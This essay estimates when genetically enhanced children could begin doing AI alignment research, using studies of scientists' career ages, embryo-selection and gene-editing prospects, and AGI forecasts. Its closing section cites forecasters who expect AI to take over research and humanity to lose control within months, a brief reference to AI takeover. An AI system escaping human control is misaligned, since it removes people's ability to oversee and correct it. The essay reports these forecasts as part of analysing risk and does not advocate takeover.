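The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, begun in 1972, gave American children aged 13 or younger the SAT, a university entrance test meant for much older pupils, and has tracked the high scorers since. In *When Less Is More*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012) used its records on 3,467 children in the top 1% for mathematics, who were between 42 and 50 at the last count. They compared 363 who had skipped at least one school grade after the test with 657 who had not, but who had similar scores, interests and family backgrounds.

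| Children, and when the study found them | Median age at first scientific paper: no skip | Median age: skipped | Ever published: no skip | Ever published: skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1%, 1972–74 | 28.0 | 25.2 | 6% | 13% |
| Top 0.5%, 1976–79 | 27.2 | 25.5 | 21% | 26% |
| Top 0.01%, 1980–83 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 24% | 38% |

The typical member of these groups who published first did so at 25 to 28, though a few published as teenagers and others only in their late thirties. Those who earned science doctorates finished at a median age of 27.8 if they had not skipped a grade and 26.2 if they had. The median for all American doctorates in science and engineering was nearly 32 in 2003. Highly able people therefore seem to finish their training four or five years early, although part of the gap may be because many of them studied a decade or more before 2003.

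For enhancement, it matters more whether extra ability still saves time among people who are already very able. Children in the first group were one in 100, and those in the third were one in 10,000. Among those who didn't skip a grade, the rarer children published about two years earlier. Among those who did, they published slightly later. The groups also grew up at different times, and the medians for the third group come from only about 16 people who hadn't skipped and 26 who had. Still, a large gain in speed from the higher ability should be visible here, and the gain is at most two years. The rarer children were much more likely to publish at all.

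Even so, most of them never published a scientific paper, and the famous lists of prodigies leave these people out. About three in five of the grade skippers in the top 0.01%, and three in four of the others, have no paper.

Across all three groups, skipping a grade brought the first paper forward by a year and a half, from age 27.1 to 25.6. The advantage was nearly three years in the oldest group but only about four months in the youngest, whose members had other ways to move ahead, such as taking university courses while still at school. An enhanced child with a good education would probably get this benefit anyway, and further acceleration may save little more.

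### An earlier first success with the same peak

Research on eminent people gives ability a larger role. Psychologists often cite a ten-year rule, which says that reaching a world-class standard in any field takes about a decade of intense practice. Simonton (2000), in *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise*, argues that the rule fits chess players and violinists better than it fits creative people. In an earlier study of 120 classical composers, he found that the most productive and admired spent fewer years training before they began to compose seriously, and fewer years composing before they wrote anything that lasted. He reports that studies of scientists have found much the same.

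Comparing great composers with slightly less great ones partly avoids the problem with lists of prodigies, but not completely, because the 120 composers don't include anyone who learned quickly but wrote nothing memorable. Simonton also reports that formal training beyond a certain amount sometimes goes with less creative achievement. If that holds for alignment, an enhanced student would do well to leave university earlier than their teachers advise.

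Simonton's formula for a creative career shows how ability could bring the first success forward without moving the peak. Simonton (1991) draws the curve for people with high and low creative potential who start at 20 or at 30. In all four cases output peaks about two decades into the career. Potential changes only c, the constant that sets the height of the curve. Adding up the output from the start of the career to year t gives

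N(t) = c × [(1 − e^(−at))/a − (1 − e^(−bt))/b]

Suppose that N counts only important contributions, that a is 0.04 and b is 0.05, as before, and that an ordinary good scientist takes 20 years to reach N = 1. A scientist with four times the potential would take about eight and a half years, and one with ten times the potential about five. All three would still peak 22 years into their careers. Someone with four times the usual potential who began at 26 could therefore expect to make a first important contribution at 34 or 35 and to be most productive at 48.

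The multiples are invented, and nobody knows by what factor c would grow for each ten points of IQ. N is only an average. If contributions come at random, there is a 37% chance that a scientist has made none by the time N reaches one. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect ability to matter more than the ages at first publication suggest. Those ages depend mostly on when students join a laboratory, but how soon they write an important paper depends on how good they are.

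### Physics in the 1920s

Physicists born in 1900 did their great work much younger than those born in 1940, though they had no more innate ability. The usual explanation is quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at the atomic scale, which physicists developed between 1900 and 1927. Jones and Weinberg use it to examine what makes it easier for young scientists to do major work in a field.

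The share of physics laureates who did their prize-winning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934. Both dates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 1905 to 1942. Chemistry and medicine had no similar peaks, so the cause was probably something in physics rather than, for example, the First World War or a general change in university hiring.

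Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he developed matrix mechanics, the first full version of quantum mechanics, in 1925, and he added the uncertainty principle two years later. He wasn't unusually young for a physicist of his time. Wolfgang Pauli did his prize-winning work at 25 and Paul Dirac at 26. Heisenberg had nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, then central to a physicist's education. Four years later that gap hardly mattered, because he and others were replacing the physics he had failed to learn.

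The story suggests two causes, and Jones and Weinberg look for both in the data. One is that the young physicists had less to learn. If so, students should have finished sooner and the best papers should have relied on more recent work, and both happened. The share of physics laureates who had their highest degree by 25 rose and fell along with the share who did great work young. To measure reliance on recent work, Jones and Weinberg calculated the average age of the papers cited by each year's 100 most cited physics papers, and compared it with the average in other sciences. Physicists' preference for recent work was strongest in 1935. The arrival of newcomers doesn't fully explain this preference, because individual physicists also began to cite newer papers than they had before, a tendency that peaked in about 1920.

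The other possible cause is theoretical work. A theorist can reason from a few principles, while an experimenter often needs years to gather evidence and learn which instruments to trust. The chance that a prize-winning contribution in physics was theoretical peaked at 46% in 1933. Across all three sciences, theorists did their prize-winning work 4.4 years earlier than empiricists, with a standard error of 0.9.

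The turn to theory can't explain much of the change by itself. Even if there had been no theorists before, a rise to 46% would have lowered the average age by only 0.46 × 4.4, or about two years. Jones and Weinberg also find that the fall in age and the later rise appear among theorists and empiricists separately. Most of the effect must therefore come from something that lowered the age of both groups. A good candidate is that older knowledge suddenly became less valuable, though Jones and Weinberg don't claim to have proved this.

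In their data on laureates, each additional year of age at the highest degree was associated with a delay of only 0.3 years in the great achievement. At that rate, an enhanced student who took a doctorate at 21 instead of 31 would reach that achievement just three years sooner. Jones's evidence from the world wars suggests a much larger effect.

The two results measure different things. Laureates take their degrees early or late for many reasons, including the customs of their countries, and some do original research for years before they receive a doctorate. In those cases the date of the degree has little to do with when they were ready to do research. A war, by contrast, interrupts the learning itself. Saving a year of training therefore probably brings major work forward by more than 0.3 years, but the wartime estimate is too imprecise to show whether the gain is a full year.

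### Two kinds of economist

Economics allows a closer comparison between kinds of work, because theorists and fact-gatherers work in the same departments. Weinberg and Galenson (2019), in *Creative Careers*, studied 31 laureates born in or before 1926. They call an economist conceptual if he reasons from assumptions, and experimental if he draws general conclusions from accumulated facts, whether or not he runs experiments. To place each laureate on a scale between the two, they counted the equations, proofs and stated assumptions in his most important works and compared these with the references to particular places, periods and industries.

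Their main result is that the most conceptual laureate was most likely to produce his best work at 25, and the most experimental in his mid-fifties. A gap of 30 years within one discipline would make the type of problem far more important than anything else in this debate. However, the figure of 25 describes only Harry Markowitz, who scores 115 on their scale, while Gérard Debreu comes next with 77. A simpler straight-line fit to the laureates' ages puts the expected age of the best work at 32 for Markowitz and 37 for Debreu.

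The gap also depends on how one chooses the best work. Weinberg and Galenson mainly used the year whose publications were later cited most, but they repeated the straight-line calculation with dates from two other studies.

| How the best work was dated | Most experimental | Most conceptual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited year | 53.2 | 32.5 | 20.7 |
| Jones's dates | 42.0 | 29.1 | 12.9 |
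| Van Dalen's dates | 43.1 | 32.6 | 10.5 |

All three place the best conceptual work at around age 30, and they differ mostly on the experimental economists. The gap of 10 to 20 years between conceptual and experimental economists is still much larger than the 4.4 years between theorists and empiricists in the natural sciences, perhaps because it compares economists at the two ends of a scale.

People rarely move along this scale as they age. Differences between the laureates account for 72% of the variation in how conceptual their important works were, and age accounts for about 1%. Someone who is a conceptual thinker at 25 will probably still be one at 60, but will have fewer great ideas. Selecting embryos for general intelligence wouldn't obviously produce more people of one type than the other.

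### Machine learning and alignment

Machine learning had its own upheaval in 2012, when a program called AlexNet recognised images far more accurately than earlier methods. It used deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units arranged in layers and which most specialists had considered impractical. Two of the three people who built AlexNet were graduate students, and the third, their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, was in his mid-sixties.

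In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed more than 5,000 scientists who were active at the leading machine learning conferences in the decade before AlexNet appeared in 2012. The most successful scientists, and those in established teams, were slower to change direction. Scientists who stuck to their old topics published more papers, but their work had less impact after 2012. Expertise in the older statistical methods had lost some of its value, much as classical electromagnetism had for Heisenberg's generation, so newcomers had less to catch up on.

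This supports the idea that new fields favour newcomers, who need not be young. Bao and colleagues compare scientists by their past success and by how far they moved from their earlier work, and they point out that when geologists accepted plate tectonics, senior scientists in some cases changed their minds faster than junior ones. Some of the scientists who succeeded in deep learning had also been working towards it for a long time. Yann LeCun, who began working on neural networks as a doctoral student in the 1980s, was still at the front of the field in 2013, when he helped to found a conference devoted to deep learning. *Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) cites his early work as a foundation of backpropagation, the standard method by which neural networks learn from their errors.

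Kamal and Baten examined more than 28 million papers from all fields and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors wrote more disruptive papers. The correlation is 0.11, so the share of first-time authors accounts for only about 1% of the variation in disruption scores, and Larrègue and Gingras dispute what those scores mean. Teams with a larger share of first-time authors also scored higher on a second measure, based on unusual combinations of references. But their papers received fewer citations overall, and the first-time authors in this study could be any age.

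How soon enhanced children could contribute to alignment depends a good deal on which kind of work the field needs. Benson-Tilsen thinks it lacks insight, which would make the work conceptual and favour people in their twenties and early thirties. If progress instead comes from years of watching how AI systems behave and learning which warning signs matter, the work will be more like experimental economics and favour older people. Alignment researchers already do both kinds, so the easier parts of each would presumably be done before the children could start.

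### Whether the field will still be young

A child born in 2030 turns 25 in 2055, 43 years after AlexNet. The same interval after Heisenberg's matrix mechanics ends in 1968, by which time the share of physics laureates who did great work young had been falling for decades. If machine learning ages as physics did, enhanced children will have a lot to learn and will join a field with many older experts, so the field's youth today won't help them.

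The age at which researchers do their major work could rise more slowly in alignment than in the rest of AI. Enhanced children would be needed only if alignment were still unsolved when they grew up, and a field that has made little progress has few established results to learn. Physics before 1925 was in a roughly similar state, with many experimental findings and no theory that explained them. A halt to frontier AI development would also slow the growth in what students need to know about current systems.

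By 2055, though, there may be forty years of alignment proposals that don't work, and a newcomer would need to know at least why the main ones failed. Benson-Tilsen recalls that it takes years just to get through the wrong preconceptions, which suggests that this could take longer than learning a finished theory. Very able people might skip most of this literature, as Heisenberg did with electromagnetism, but that would work only if they happened to skip the parts they didn't need.

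### What could hold them back

The first enhanced children will probably have only small genetic gains, which would hardly change when a typical child starts research. In the study of precocious children, those with one-in-10,000 ability published their first paper at most two years earlier than those with one-in-100 ability, a difference of about 21 IQ points. In proportion, even a gain of nine points would save less than a year.

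A small gain in IQ affects the number of very able people more than it affects how fast any of them develops. If every child in a group of 100,000 gained nine IQ points, about 90 would reach a level that only 10 would have reached otherwise. With more such people, there is a greater chance that one of them starts exceptionally early, so the first contribution from a large cohort could come sooner even though the average starting age would hardly change.

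Enhanced children will also depend on other people. The two students who built AlexNet had a supervisor who had worked on neural networks for decades, while the first enhanced cohort will all be beginners at the same time. Kamal and Baten find that beginners' teams are more disruptive when their colleagues are in the first ten years of their careers than when they are more senior, so ordinary researchers in their early thirties might be better colleagues for the first cohort than famous professors. Later cohorts could also get help from the first.

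Finally, the children may want to do something else. Even in the top 0.01% for mathematics, only 29% of those who skipped a grade and 18% of the others earned a science doctorate. Some chose medicine or law instead. At those rates, 180 to 290 people in a cohort of 1,000 would earn science doctorates, and if 5% of them chose alignment, 9 to 15 people would work on it. These rates come from children of the 1970s and 1980s, who hadn't been told that the future might depend on their choice of career. Enhanced children who knew why some people had wanted them to exist might choose alignment more often, or they might resent the expectation and avoid it.

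Having few recruits would delay the first major contribution even if each of them started young. Suppose that every researcher has a 1% chance of making one each year. The average wait for the first would be about a year and a half with 100 researchers and more than ten years with 10.

### Ages for a first useful and a first major contribution

These estimates count years from birth and apply to enhanced people who go into research. A useful contribution is competent original work that helps other researchers, and a major one changes what they do.

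| Contribution | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First useful contribution | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| First major contribution | 25 | 35 | 45 |

A few people in a large cohort could be doing useful work at 20. Chandrasekhar was at 19, and some of the precocious children published as teenagers, but somebody would have to give such young researchers money and problems to work on before they had any qualifications. The central figure of 26 lies between the median ages at first publication for those who skipped a grade and those who didn't. Greater ability could lower the figure a little, but a first paper isn't always useful, which would raise it, and these effects roughly cancel. The high figure is Jones's estimate of the age at which careers start, and it applies if high ability leads people to learn more instead of starting sooner.

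Making a major contribution at 25, about the age at which Heisenberg, Pauli and Dirac made theirs, requires both a very able person and a conceptual breakthrough in a field where old knowledge has just lost its value, so no one should plan on it. The central estimate is 35 or 36. It starts from Jones's figure of about 40 for the recent peak age, then subtracts roughly three years for theoretical work and a year and a half for finishing a doctorate five years earlier. The deduction for theoretical work is less than the full 4.4 years because the peak already includes some theorists. Simonton's formula gives 34 or 35 for someone who starts at 26 with four times the usual potential, but the two estimates agree partly by luck, since that multiple was a guess.

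The high figure of 45 is close to the average age at which recent laureates did their work. It assumes that enhancement saves no time and that long experience helps in alignment research. It is not an upper limit, because the most experimental economists did their major work even later. Estimates for children from a single round of embryo selection should be closer to the high figures than to the central ones. The low figures are plausible only for a cohort with much larger gains.

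## When enhanced cohorts could be born and reach research age

When an enhanced cohort could be born depends on the method. Some children whose parents selected them as embryos using a genetic score are already at school. Nobody has yet been born from an egg grown from stem cells, or from an embryo with hundreds of edits. The methods that will take longest to develop are also expected to bring the largest gains, so the first enhanced children will differ least from everyone else.

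### Choosing among a handful of embryos

City News Service's *Super babies?*, citing a Washington Post investigation, says that the oldest known children born after polygenic screening are over five, and that there were hundreds of such children worldwide in 2025. The first were therefore born in about 2020, and their parents were probably trying to avoid disease. *How to Make Superbabies* says that the first company to sell selection specifically for enhancement was Heliospect, which began quietly in about 2023. The first children chosen for predicted intelligence were therefore probably born in about 2024.

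According to Martschenko and Trejo's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, at least two companies, Nucleus and Herasight, now sell such predictions. In late 2026, Nucleus still listed intelligence among the traits it predicts, and it also offered screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

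In September 2026, Nucleus announced a new model and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. *AI Designer Babies?* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Compared with picking an embryo at random, parents gain half of that, or about 7 points. With five embryos, they gain about 5. Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings. Using 0.19 for v in the formula for the gain from selection gives 7.1 points for ten embryos, so the claimed gain is correct if the claimed accuracy is correct.

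An independent estimate is a little lower. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, uses a large study of siblings to estimate that any such score could reach at most 14% accuracy for IQ. At that accuracy, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 6 points, less than the 8 points by which a person's results typically differ between two tests taken a month apart. The scores available when Gusev wrote reached only 4.9% accuracy.

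Gusev relies on siblings because a score can look more accurate among strangers than it is within a family. People who are genetically alike often live in the same regions and have similar incomes, so the score partly reflects their circumstances. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so only differences in their DNA can help the parents choose. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says that the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only 5% among siblings and almost none among people of color. Gwern's higher limit of 9 points used an accuracy estimate that did not come from siblings.

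Nucleus claims 19%, above Gusev's maximum of 14%, possibly because it corrects for errors in the test. Its data come from the UK Biobank, a large British research database, whose short reasoning test gives somewhat different results when people repeat it. GeneSmith puts the correlation between two sittings at about 0.61. If Nucleus used a similar figure, its accuracy before the correction was about 0.19 × 0.61, or 12%, which is below Gusev's maximum. The correction is reasonable, but it makes the claim depend on the estimate of that correlation as well.

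The table applies the same formula to all three accuracies and to larger numbers of embryos.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain at 4.9% accuracy | Gain at 14% (Gusev's maximum) | Gain at 19% (Nucleus's claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 500 | 7.1 | 12.1 | 14.0 |

In practice, the gain will often be smaller. Gusev thinks ten healthy embryos is already optimistic for one couple. Parents also care about health, and *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how Herasight and Genomic Prediction help them choose by combining many disease risks into a single measure. Parents who gave equal weight to IQ and to an unrelated health score would lose about 30% of the IQ gain, so 6 points would become a little over 4.

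The gain is also only an average. If a score accounts for 19% of the variance between siblings, the chance that it correctly picks the cleverer of two is

½ + arcsin(√0.19)/π ≈ 0.64

A coin toss would pick the smarter of two embryos half the time. In September 2026, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. Even if the watchdog is right, selecting embryos this way could still raise IQ by several points on average.

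Doctors' organisations are more sceptical. Freedom Bunker reports that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic screening unproven and advised against using it in clinics. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers the scores too unreliable, according to WYSU (2026), an American public radio station. Gusev discusses a study with an unexplained result, in which genetic variants that seemed to raise a child's IQ tended to go with lower IQ when the parents carried them. He suspects hidden errors in the data, which could also distort the scores that companies sell.

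Selecting among ten embryos would yield a gain of roughly 3 to 7 points, and for many couples the gain will be near the bottom of that range.

### Choosing among hundreds of embryos

Each round of IVF yields only a limited number of eggs. If laboratories could grow eggs from stem cells, a couple could have hundreds of embryos to choose from. The startup Conception hopes to make human eggs starting from ordinary blood cells. Its rival Ovelle wants to make eggs mature faster than they do naturally by supplying the proteins that control maturation. In early 2025, GeneSmith guessed that $50 million might bring Ovelle's method forward by about a year.

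The gain from each additional embryo shrinks as the number grows. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 10.5 points from 100 embryos and about 12 from 500, close to the figures in the table for Gusev's maximum accuracy. Going from 10 embryos to 100 adds about four points, and from 100 to 500 only about two, because the gap between the best embryo and the second best narrows. A much larger gain would require iterated embryo selection.

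Before the first birth, a company has to make a human egg that can be fertilised and show that the resulting embryos are normal, presumably by raising healthy animals first. It also needs a country that allows doctors to implant the embryos. If someone made a usable human egg in 2028, the first birth would come in 2031 or 2032, after two or three years of safety work and a pregnancy. Since nobody has announced such an egg, 2035 is a more reasonable guess. The first parents would probably be infertile couples who wanted one healthy child and were not trying to choose the best of 500 embryos.

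### Editing at hundreds of sites

Of the three methods, only editing could produce the very large gains that Benson-Tilsen's argument requires. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would raise a child's expected IQ by about 50 points, whatever the parents' IQs. It also estimates that, with better data, 300 edits could give someone a higher genetic predisposition to genius than anyone who has ever lived.

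These numbers are much less certain than those for selection. A score can help in choosing embryos even if it relies on a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does. Editing that variant would achieve nothing. GeneSmith's co-founder wrote software to find the variants that matter, and the 50-point estimate allows for some error. But when they improved the software, their estimates of the benefits of editing against disease fell. Their estimate of the gain in life expectancy fell to a third of the original after they found they had misread how a study reported its results. If edited cells were used only for eggs, half of the child's DNA would come from unedited sperm, roughly halving the gain from editing.

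The technique is also far from ready. An editor injected into a newly fertilised egg has about a day to work before the first cell division, which is enough for perhaps five changes. If scientists edit stem cells instead, they can check each change before making more, but in early 2025 the record was about ten cumulative edits. The estimate of 50 IQ points from 500 edits averages 0.1 points per edit, so ten edits would add one point, or somewhat more if they targeted the variants with the largest effects.

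Scientists then have to turn the edited cells into a child. GeneSmith's preferred method, super-SOX, has produced healthy mice. The next step is to use it to produce monkeys and show that they survive to adulthood as often as other monkeys do. In the United States, a clause in the annual budget law stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for germline editing. The essay lists more than a dozen countries with no law against it and five whose laws allow exceptions, including Italy and the United Arab Emirates, so the first birth could take place abroad.

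Developers disagree about how long this will take. GeneSmith thinks a related method, combining chosen chromosomes from different sperm, might work in "a couple of years" with luck, although almost nobody has studied it. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight says editing at many sites "may be quite a few years away" (SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*). GeneSmith's company works on editing and Anomaly's sells selection, so each has a commercial reason for his view.

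The first child from edited stem cells could be born around 2033. This assumes full funding in 2027, three years to make monkeys from heavily edited cells, two more years to watch the monkeys, and one year for a human pregnancy. GeneSmith expects the first use to be preventing a disease, which needs only a few edits. If hundreds of edits for intelligence followed two years later, the first child with those edits would be born in 2035. These durations are guesses, and they leave out failed experiments and legal delays.

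A cohort of edited children would probably arrive some years after the first one. Polygenic screening took about five years to go from its first known birth to hundreds of births, even though it fits into ordinary IVF and is legal in the United States. If heavy editing spread as quickly from a first birth in 2035, there would be a few hundred edited children by 2040. Editing could easily spread more slowly if doctors waited to see how the first children developed.

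### When the children reach each age

The table uses 18 for the end of school, Jones's average starting ages of 23 for 1900 and 31 for 2000, and his recent peak age of 40. For a late case, it uses 48, Jones and Weinberg's average for physics laureates since 1980.

| Year of birth | Age 18 | Age 23 | Age 31 | Age 40 | Age 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2038 | 2043 | 2051 | 2060 | 2068 |
| 2025 | 2043 | 2048 | 2056 | 2065 | 2073 |
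| 2030 | 2048 | 2053 | 2061 | 2070 | 2078 |
| 2035 | 2053 | 2058 | 2066 | 2075 | 2083 |
| 2040 | 2058 | 2063 | 2071 | 2080 | 2088 |

The children born in 2020 after screening will finish school in 2038. If they start research at 31, the usual age for eminent innovators, they will start in 2051 and reach their peak in 2060. The second row better fits children chosen for predicted intelligence, because most of them were born in 2024 or later. They will be 31 in about 2056.

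A cohort of a few hundred heavily edited children, born in 2040, would finish school in 2058 and turn 31 in 2071 and 40 in 2080. Very able people may start sooner. The central ages for enhanced researchers are 26 for a first useful contribution and 35 for a first major one, which the cohort would reach in 2066 and 2075. The low ages are 20 and 25, which it would reach in 2060 and 2065. A single edited child born in 2035 would reach each age five years before the cohort.

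The first plausible cohort of strongly enhanced children would therefore be born 20 years after the first screened children. That gap is longer than the 17 years between starting research at 23 and reaching a peak at 40.

### How many exceptional people each cohort would add

The children already born could still matter if a small rise in average IQ produced many exceptional researchers. The normal distribution gives a way to check. Suppose that IQ has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that a method raises the mean by g points without changing the spread, and that an exceptional researcher needs an IQ of at least 160. The expected number of such people among N children is

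N × [1 − Φ((160 − 100 − g)/15)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With g at 6, the threshold is 3.6 standard deviations above the new mean instead of 4, and the share above it is 0.000159.

| Average gain in IQ | People at 160 or above per 1,000 births | Births needed for 100 such people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 3,200,000 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 1,400,000 |
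| 6 | 0.16 | 630,000 |
| 12 | 0.69 | 150,000 |
| 50 | 250 | 400 |
| 75 (Benson-Tilsen's target) | 840 | 120 |

A gain of six IQ points would make an IQ of 160 or higher five times as common, but still rare. Among 1,000 children, probably more than had been born after screening by 2025, the expected number with such an IQ would rise from 0.03 to 0.16, so most likely there would be none. A gain of 50 points would produce about 250 in a group of the same size.

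The result also depends on the parents. City News Service describes the customers as mostly technology executives, investors and founders, whose children might have above-average IQs anyway. If those children would have averaged 115 without selection, a six-point gain would raise the expected number at 160 or above from 1.3 to 4.7 per 1,000. Selection would then add about three people per 1,000, not all of whom would become scientists. The numbers are the same for children of average parents if the threshold is lowered to 145.

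Two of the assumptions are doubtful. IQ may not follow a normal curve so far from the mean, where there is little test data, and an IQ of 160 is only a stand-in for the ability to do exceptional research. The figures in the rows for 50 and 75 points also depend on the effects of hundreds of edits simply adding up, which nobody has tested in a person.

A weak method could make up for its small gain if enough people used it. Nucleus's founder, quoted in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, says that one in 50 Americans is now conceived through IVF. With about 3.6 million births a year in the United States, that is 72,000 children. If all their parents chose the embryo with the highest predicted IQ and gained six points, 11 or 12 of the children born each year would reach an IQ of 160, compared with two or three without selection. Producing 100 such people would take almost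 nine years of births, and about 20 of them would have reached 160 without selection. If all IVF parents began selecting in 2030, the hundredth would be born in late 2038 and turn 31 in 2069, only two years before the edited cohort of 2040 would reach that age.

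## How the arrival dates compare with forecasts of transformative AI

A child born in 2030 who starts research at 31 will start in 2061. The first plausible cohort of heavily edited children, born around 2040, would start in 2071. At the end of 2026, some prominent forecasters expected AI systems to take over AI research within about a year, which would be more than 30 years before any of these children started. The typical member of a large expert panel put AGI at 2050, if it comes this century at all, and on that view the children have a fair chance of starting before it arrives.

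### Forecasts for the next few years

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. For some time its main milestone was the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, another member of the group, Brendan Halstead, gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

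In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. This is roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. All of them expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

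Their main reason was a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, on how fast the AI company Anthropic is progressing. thezvi summarises it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't check the evidence on whether the acceleration will last.

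Three months earlier, the probability of a speedup this large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the group's models. Eli Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030. A forecast that moves three years because of one report could move back. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling mistakes. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

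Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that the tasks it can complete in real research are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, so he and METR may each be right about different companies.

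Even if Naam is right, genetically enhanced children would have little chance to contribute before research is automated, unless the error in the forecast is very large. If automated research were ten years away instead of one, it would arrive in 2036, when a child born in 2030 would be six.

Heads of AI companies also give early dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, and defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026)). In December 2025 he said five to ten years. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously (Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026)). OpenAI's date in the table is a target, so missing it would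 not show that the company's forecasts were wrong.

The table adds two common reference points, the forecasting site Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| OpenAI (September 2026) | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
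| Hassabis (October 2026) | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | The "first general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | Human-level machine intelligence | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts (April–May 2026) | AI that outperforms strong professionals in all desk-based work | 2050, if before 2100 |

### What the expert panel's 2050 means

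The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a strict definition of AGI. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median year was 2050, but only on the assumption that this happens. The overall probability for any year is therefore

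P(AGI by year y) = 0.8 × P(AGI by year y, if before 2100)

The experts' median conditional probabilities were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The overall probabilities are about 20%, 40% and 60%, though multiplying two medians gives only an approximation. People who quote this survey as "AGI by 2050" leave out the roughly 60% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. On these numbers, it is far from settled that enhanced children would come too late.

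The wording may also make the dates look late, because after someone builds AGI, a majority of experts could take years to agree that it exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the design of an earlier survey of the same panel.

There are better reasons to think the experts' dates are too late. They answered in April and May 2026, before METR's report. The median expert predicted that the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours long. By 8 May a model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts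 also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

This record covers short-term predictions, mostly about abilities that were already improving, so it is weaker evidence about whether AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 52% thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary, even though 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that only 13% expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. Twenty-five years from the survey is 2051, when a child born in 2030 will be 21. The sample is small, but most of these researchers would probably expect superintelligence to arrive before the child could contribute to research.

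*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasts, which generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of expert and considers none of them especially reliable. It would be unwise to rule out transformative AI arriving in the 2050s because of forecasts made in one alarming autumn, but 2050 is also hard to justify as the most likely date, since the panel that chose it has so far underestimated the pace of progress.

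### Which event the children have to beat

*Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi) lists possible milestones and distinguishes the date when AI takes over AI research from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Genetically enhanced children would have to contribute before the Point of No Return to make a difference.

Forecasters who expect AI to take over research in 2027 generally think the point of no return could follow quickly. Lifland worries that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months. According to thezvi, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months at the current pace. If the two events are a year or two apart, which one we compare with the children's arrival matters less than whether they start research at 26 or 31.

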